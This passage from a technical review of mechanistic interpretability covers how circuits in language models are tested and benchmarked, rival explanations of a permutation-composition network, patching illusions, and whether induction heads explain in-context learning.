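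Self-repair can happen without a backup head. A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a name because earlier heads are predicting it. Suppose the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" by 3 and the copy-suppression heads respond by lowering it by 1. If a researcher removes the name movers, the suppression also disappears, so the measured effect is 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in one narrow task.

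Layer normalisation can offset part of the effect of removing a head. It divides the residual vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. In an invented example, a head contributes 4 to the logit gap before normalisation, the other components contribute 12, and S is 4, so the gap is 16/4 = 4. Removing the head would reduce the gap to 12/4 = 3 if S stayed the same, but if S falls to 3.6, the gap is 12/3.6 = 3.33. Normalisation has then offset a third of the expected drop, even though no other component has changed what it does.

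*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this in real models by removing a head and freezing every later component except the normalisation. A significant part of the lost logit difference still came back. This kind of repair depends on the remaining components. If they favoured the wrong answer, a smaller normalisation scale S would make the damage worse.

### Formal tests of six circuits

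A score of 87% does not indicate how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three null hypotheses:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit scores higher than the model between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the original model's scores.
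- **Minimality.** Removing any one of the circuit's connections nearly always matters more than removing an irrelevant connection. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

A circuit passes a test if the data do not reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The researchers tested two circuits from compiled programs, whose algorithms they knew, and four that other researchers had found in trained models:

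| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| "John and Mary" | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The induction and Python circuits come from small models, and the last two come from GPT-2 Small. Passing a test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit can also pass when there is too little data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real flaw.

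A circuit can also fail the equivalence test while closely matching the model, because the test counts only which of the two scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that scores 1% below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The "John and Mary" circuit could fail simply because it is usually a little weaker than the model.

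A difference in testing may partly explain why the circuit failed on minimality when earlier work had found that every head matters. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could remove a head's substitutes first. Shi and colleagues removed a single connection and left the rest of the circuit in place, so if two connections do the same job, each looks unnecessary. Some of the circuit does seem to be unnecessary, though, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

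These circuits are still far better than chance. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing each of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing random sets of the same size from outside the circuit.

The choice of ablation also affected the results of this test. When activations were replaced with ones from altered prompts, removing either the "John and Mary" circuit or the later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

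### A common benchmark

Even if no single procedure is right, researchers can agree on one for comparisons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the prompts, the replacement prompts and the scoring. One of its two tracks ranks circuit-finding methods on four tasks, including "John and Mary" sentences, arithmetic and science questions.

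Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the intact model. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the model. CMD (circuit–model distance) increases with any difference from the model, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both.

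In a 2025 competition, three teams submitted eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these results for GPT-2 Small on the "John and Mary" task, among others:

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | – |
| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, replacement prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 |
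| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Filtering out connections with unstable effects | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 |

Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of running a separate experiment for each one. Its two rows differ only in the ablation used to find the circuits. The benchmark tests every circuit with replacement prompts, so the method did much better when the search also used them, as Miller and colleagues would have predicted.

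A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did. Such circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the 0.03 in the same row must come from a different set of circuits. The method can find components that help with the task or components that reproduce the model's behaviour, but the two sets differ.

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depends on which score is used. Good results on one model also don't guarantee good results on another. The path-scoring method had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random choice scored 0.72.

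Newer methods score better on parts of the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the RelP method had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that their method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD on the public test data than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method.

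Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise how the benchmark scores circuits. CPR and CMD give the step from 1% to 2% of a model the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, where almost any method has already recovered the behaviour. The researchers propose giving more weight to small circuits and adding two measures. "Kill" is the damage to the task when the circuit is removed. "Net" is that damage minus the average damage to other tasks, so a circuit gets less credit for components that the model needs for everything. JuntaLearner did better on both measures, but its usual training objective rewards almost the same quantity as "kill", so its CMD result is more independent evidence.

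### Bounds for researchers who keep checking

Each of these scores is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. A researcher who checks the result after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts, and stops when it looks good, has several chances to get a good score by luck. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one check. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) applies intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. With 95% probability, the true average lies inside the intervals for all sample sizes at once.

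The simplest version divides the permitted error, δ = 0.05, among all possible sample sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n prompts is the average so far plus or minus

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that at least one interval misses the true average is at most 5%. After 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the equivalent interval that is valid for only one look.

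A second version of the interval is much narrower when scores vary little. It tests each possible average m with an imaginary gambler, who bets that the true average is something else, at odds that would be fair if m were right. If m is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The interval therefore excludes every m against which the gambler has done so. On the "John and Mary" task, this version gave a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 prompts. To establish that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, Asiaee needed 102 prompts with this version and 1,875 with the simple one.

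These guarantees cover a single circuit chosen in advance. Someone who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one has to correct for the selection, for example by allowing each test only a twentieth of the total error probability.

Asiaee stresses that the bounds apply only to the chosen score and interventions. In one experiment, a compressed image classifier agreed with the original in 98.4% of tests when each test swapped about a tenth of its internal units between images, but in only 55.9% when each test swapped about half. Both estimates can be accurate because they measure agreement under different interventions.

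The results for GPT-2 Small also depend on the test. Asiaee limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model counts as a perfect match, and the extreme values that Miller and colleagues found disappear. Three name movers alone recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, almost as much as the 97.2% for 13 heads. But the test copies activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one, and the name movers' activations already reflect the work of the earlier heads that located the repeated name. The narrow interval around 96.4% is therefore strong evidence that these three heads carry the answer, but it doesn't show that they can compute it without the earlier heads.

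## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

A high score for one explanation doesn't rule out a rival that nobody tested. Two teams showed this when they studied the same small network and reached conflicting conclusions about its algorithm. The network has one hidden layer and no attention heads, and its task has few enough possible inputs for researchers to check them all.

### One network, two algorithms

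The network's task is to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items into the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 permutations of five items, together with this rule for combining them, form what mathematicians call a group. Each input is a pair of permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix M(x) to every element x, so that M(x)M(y) = M(xy). In their account, the network looks up M(x) and M(y), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer z by

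score(z) = trace(M(xy) M(z)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, which the product equals when z is the right answer.

Scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. One represents each permutation as a 4×4 matrix and the other as a single number, for a total of 17 numbers per permutation. The weights that read the inputs used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the product matrix from the hidden layer. Removing the parts their account requires destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

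Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the single-number case. They argued that the network works with cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move item 5 to place 1". In their example, one neuron checks whether the combined permutation belongs to this set by adding two numbers:

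| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation moves item 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The next moves the item in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when k is the same in both rows, which means item 5 ends up in place 1. Otherwise, either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed is active and raises the logits of permutations that put item 5 somewhere else. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of an item with a place, identify the answer.

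When Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that did not fit this pattern for any type of coset, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. Their account also predicted that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value would improve the network. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so a single neuron can't distinguish a negative sum from numbers that cancel. The replacement reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the traces, so the 84.8% figure doesn't favor either account.

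Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that both papers had passed peer review. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Each neuron uses a single representation, and its input weights are also constant on cosets. The two properties occur together exactly when the weights come from a set of vectors that the matrices permute. For the 4×4 matrices, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors, and M(x) rearranges them the same way x rearranges the five items.

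If b and b′ are two of these vectors and a is a fixed vector, one neuron computes

ReLU(bᵀM(x)a − aᵀM(y)b′)

and contributes to the logit of each candidate z in proportion to −bᵀM(z)b′. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. Neither earlier paper had described how the neurons fit together in this way. The new account also explained a puzzle in the data of Chughtai and colleagues, who had found that networks learn this representation much more often than another one with 4×4 matrices. The other one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons.

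Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs about accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows an account exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest score for a wrong answer. They then calculated an upper limit on the difference between the idealised network and the real one. Wherever the gap in scores exceeds that limit, the real network must also be right. On 100 networks, their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. The coset account guaranteed 0% for all of them. The matrix account doesn't specify how the neurons multiply, and they could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

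A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against the coset account, because the proof must assume the worst case for anything an account doesn't specify. Proofs based on the new account gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from the account, such as missing pairs of vectors. They had reconciled the earlier observations but claimed to understand only about half of the networks.

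They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account can't be right. The results went in the same direction as before, so these interventions were weak evidence for cosets.

Later theory supports part of the new account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron to a single representation in a similar network that squares its sums instead of using ReLUs. The weights end up in the form bᵀM(x)a, but the proof doesn't require b to belong to a small set that the matrices permute, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

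### Many circuits for one function

An explanation is non-identifiable if an incompatible one meets the same criteria equally well. Even a very small network can have this problem. The function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The following invented network computes it both ways. Unit h₁ is A + B, h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, h₃ is 1 only when A alone is 1, and h₄ is 1 only when B alone is 1. The output is ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄), and a value above ¼ counts as 1.

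| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Whole network | h₁ and h₂ only | h₃ and h₄ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two circuits with no unit in common each give the right answer every time. A single unit can also be interpreted in two ways. A researcher could take h₁ to mean "at least one input is on" by setting a threshold between 0 and 1, or "both inputs are on" by setting it between 1 and 2. Both interpretations are compatible with the whole network's correct output, because the other units supply whatever is missing.

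Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations that passed the same tests in trained networks. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every interchange intervention had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

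As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of alternatives, but only up to four functions.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that gave the right answers on its own, whereas the completeness test used for the "John and Mary" circuit also checks what happens when parts of the circuit are removed from the whole model. Both small circuits in the invented network would fail that test, because the network can still answer without h₁ and h₂. XOR also has only four inputs, and a task with more inputs would rule out more explanations. But larger networks also allow more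 explanations. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Do two models share a circuit?

Even when researchers agree on how to extract a circuit, they may disagree about whether two circuits are the same. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studies this in models that predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu generated the proofs themselves, so they could vary names and irrelevant premises without changing the logic.

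Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, each with eight layers of 128 heads. They extracted three kinds of circuit: a compact one that preserves the right answer, a broader one that also includes the surrounding connections, and one chosen to keep the loss within a set limit. They listed the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one.

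The average overlap was 0.666, or about eight heads out of ten. But many heads had the same score, and the software settled ties by head number, which favours the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu settled the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head out of ten. For groups of connections rather than heads, the overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for random selections weighted by score.

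A high overlap can mean little even without ties. The connection groups in two extractions from the same model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. A low overlap is also hard to interpret, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two separately trained models could run the same algorithm in heads with different numbers. In one pair of examples, the ordinary and sparse models followed the same broad route from input to answer through different components.

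Other conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or treated queries and keys separately. They also removed the components that appeared only in the circuits for combined rules. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on combined-rule tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The components therefore matter for combining rules, whether or not another circuit would also pass the extraction test.

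### An effect through an unused route

Patching can give a misleading answer when researchers replace only one direction of an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until patching it changes the model's answer in the way a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can cause this change through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

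Their smallest example takes a number x, stores it in three units as (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose the network runs on 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 5:

| What the researcher patches | Units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
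| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first two units in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the halfway direction works as well as patching the third unit. The two runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference over the first and second units, giving the second a value it never normally has. Patching both of these units in full has no effect.

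Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the "John and Mary" task. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP located between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the heads that copy the right name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the equivalent correction.

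The developers of DAS disputed this interpretation in 2024. One of their arguments, according to Méloux and colleagues, was that a direction is still a useful explanation if it lets researchers predict and control the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a separate mathematical difficulty: the choice of units in their small network is arbitrary. With different axes, the same activations could be described so that the halfway direction carries the signal and the rest counts as unused. They reply that in a real transformer this would require axes that mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

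Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general way to check a learned direction. They proved that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this arithmetic, the rest of the MLP in GPT-2 Small would have an opposite effect of about 55 percentage points (46.7 − 54.7 = −8).

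The way DAS is trained often explains such excesses. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to find a direction for whether a film review is positive. Patching this direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole review did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and this held across fourteen models.

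Comparing a direction with the whole activation is therefore a good way to check the direction's size. But the comparison can't show whether the opposing part belongs to the model's normal computation, because an unused route and two active routes that cancel each other out give the same totals.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that researchers'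 different explanations of networks trained on this task describe a single solution, on which all the networks converge.

Accepting several explanations is reasonable if they agree on what someone wants to know. Either circuit in the invented XOR network predicts the network's answers, but each wrongly implies that the network would fail without it. For permutations, accepting both original explanations would also have been premature, because combining them revealed structure that neither described.

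Simplicity cannot decide between the two XOR circuits, which are equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation this way in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The proofs by Wu and colleagues use simplicity more effectively, because an explanation must shorten the check and still guarantee high accuracy. These proofs distinguished between accounts that the interventions could not. So far, though, this has worked on networks small enough to check exhaustively, and turning an informal account into a proof takes judgement.

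Another possible criterion is robustness to adversarial ablation, as in adversarial parameter decomposition, which means that removing any combination of supposedly irrelevant parts should be harmless. In the three-unit network, the explanation that only the third unit matters passes, since removing either or both of the others changes nothing. The explanation that only the halfway direction matters fails. It treats two parts as irrelevant, the third unit, which adds x to the output, and the difference between the first two units, which subtracts x. Removing both is harmless, but removing only the third unit changes the output to zero.

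However, this result depends on how researchers divide the remainder. With different axes, the remainder splits into one direction that never affects the output and another that is always zero, and the claim about the halfway direction passes the test. Adversarial ablation can therefore reject explanations that rely on hidden cancellation, but only after researchers have justified their choice of parts.

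New inputs can also distinguish between explanations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned. No unfamiliar inputs remain for permutations of five items, so researchers have to change the network or the task.

A forum post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, changed the task by training networks on two groups of 104 elements with identical tables of traces, so traces can't account for any difference between the results. The network's activations revealed which coset an answer belonged to, but no better than the representations it was already using did. This suggests that cosets add nothing to the matrix account. The author also predicted that full matrices would improve on traces less for one of the groups. Instead, the improvement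 was larger for that group, with full matrices explaining an extra 6.3% of the variance in the logits compared with 3.8% for the other group, and the author could not explain why.

The coset test is less decisive than it looks because it covered only normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets are the same. The networks of Stander and colleagues rely mostly on subgroups that are not normal. One of the two new groups has 52 non-normal subgroups of order two, one for each reflection of a 52-sided polygon, while the other has none of that order. Checking for cosets of those subgroups would test the coset account more fairly.

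## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The proposal would explain one of the most general abilities of language models by a single type of head, which researchers understood well in small models.

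To explain in-context learning, induction heads would have to match by meaning as well as by exact token. The standard rule completes the sequence A B … A with B. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models also use a looser rule, which finds an earlier A* that resembles A and uses the B* that followed it to predict B. If A and A* are words with the same meaning in two languages, this rule could help translate a sentence word by word.

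### Two definitions of in-context learning

The developers of GPT-3 had studied few-shot learning. They put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and counted how often the model then answered a new case correctly. Olsson and colleagues instead relied on the fact that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones. Written so that higher is better, their score is

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

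A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.5). "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" prefers this definition because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledges that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

### Six arguments from 34 models

The study covered 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and included more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

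The argument from timing is that the score jumps when induction heads form. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the score rose sharply from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative explanation was that other heads that build on earlier heads' output form at the same time. Large models have room for many of these, so they could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

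To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, so they let each head mix neighbouring keys:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Making induction easier is therefore enough to produce the jump, though large models could also rely on something else.

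The strongest evidence came from ablating heads in small attention-only models, where almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because it made ordinary prediction worse and left more for the context to improve. The researchers did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size.

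They also found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head but did more abstract things. One helped translate between English, French and German. They tested another on lines that each followed one of four patterns, such as a month followed by an animal, and were labelled with that pattern's number. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, and not to "grey bird". Overall, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions.

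The last two arguments are less direct. First, the induction circuit in small models could carry out the looser rule if it matched abstract features instead of tokens. Second, large models resemble small ones on all the measurements, so the same explanation may hold for both.

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence themselves. For large models, their grades were:

| Argument | Induction heads contribute | They account for most of it |
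|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | Weak, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | – | – |
| Abstract examples | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Medium, mechanistic | – |
| Extrapolation from small models | Analogy | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" assesses the claims that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, it rates the evidence as strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, it rates the evidence for the second claim as medium and correlational. The paper makes the case anyway, partly to encourage others to report inconclusive evidence.

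One of their own results suggests a problem with the score. After the jump, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large models were better at predicting tokens at every position, but they gained most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot learning improves greatly with model size, so a score that hardly changes with size can't be a good measure of it.

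### Removing a few heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) tested few-shot learning directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt labels strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar", and the model has to label a new string. With ten examples, Llama was right 91.3% of the time. They then mean-ablated the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 out of 1,024. Llama's accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 85.9%. The effect was smaller in InternLM2, where accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4%.

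In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This reduced Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage probably comes from losing the induction pattern rather than an unrelated function of the same heads. Results on ordinary language tasks were mixed. In a task about whether sentences are subjective, removing 1% of heads eliminated 64% of the benefit of examples when those heads were induction heads, and 12% when they were random. On a hate-speech task, removing induction heads was not clearly worse than removing random ones.

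This is the kind of causal evidence that the 2022 study lacked for large models. But as Crosbie and Shutova point out, disabling one mechanism can't show that it is the only one. For example, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The effect of removing induction heads may also depend on model size. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on synthetic sequences, removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance.

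### Function-vector heads

Some tasks have answers that a model can't copy from the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then supply "Cairo" itself. Researchers had found that certain heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified these heads as follows:

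1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in such prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Put the average output into the model while it reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A head's function-vector score is the average rise it causes in the probability of the correct answer across tasks. When researchers summed the outputs of the 2% of heads with the highest scores and inserted the result into models reading shuffled prompts, most models recovered most of their accuracy.

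Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the top 5–10% for induction, and vice versa, so removing the top 10% of induction heads will probably remove many function-vector heads too.

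The researchers therefore repeated the ablations, removing the heads with the highest induction scores but keeping any in the top 2% for function vectors, and then did the reverse. On 19 tasks not used for scoring, removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

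The test of few-shot accuracy somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using new tasks reduces this advantage without removing it.

Crosbie and Shutova's choice of tasks is a more likely reason for their large effects than overlap between the two types of head. They removed only 1% of heads, and the overlap among the very top heads was small in the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied. The labels in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, "Foo" and "Bar", appear in the prompt, so a head that copies the right label can supply the answer. Yin and Steinhardt took many of their tasks from a collection in which the model often has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt.

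### How the definition changes the answer

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the 2022 score, which they call the token-loss difference to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Which type of head matters more therefore depends on whether in-context learning is defined by token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy.

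In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in three new models of the 3-billion-parameter class. They also measured the effect of the ablations on the loss at each position. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text and the increase then levelled off, whereas the increase from removing induction heads kept growing as the text went on.

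The token-loss difference mostly misses damage that is equally large at both positions, as these invented numbers show:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |

Removing the function-vector heads does more damage at both positions, even though only the induction heads appear to matter in the last column. In the ordinary model that Kapl and colleagues trained, function-vector heads were indeed more important than induction heads, even for late tokens. Induction heads eventually became more important for late tokens in two other models, one built by duplicating layers during training and the other by running the same layers twice. How much a model relies on each type of head therefore also depends on how it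 was built.

### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads could still be a necessary stage in training, even if they matter less in the finished model. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, but the top induction heads never had high function-vector scores. They speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that these function-vector heads might perform both functions, and that their induction scores might fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

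Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning by removing much of the incentive to copy. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the context, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, this model correctly continued a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, for which they ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, did so 93.5% of the time, so the difference came from which tokens they excluded.

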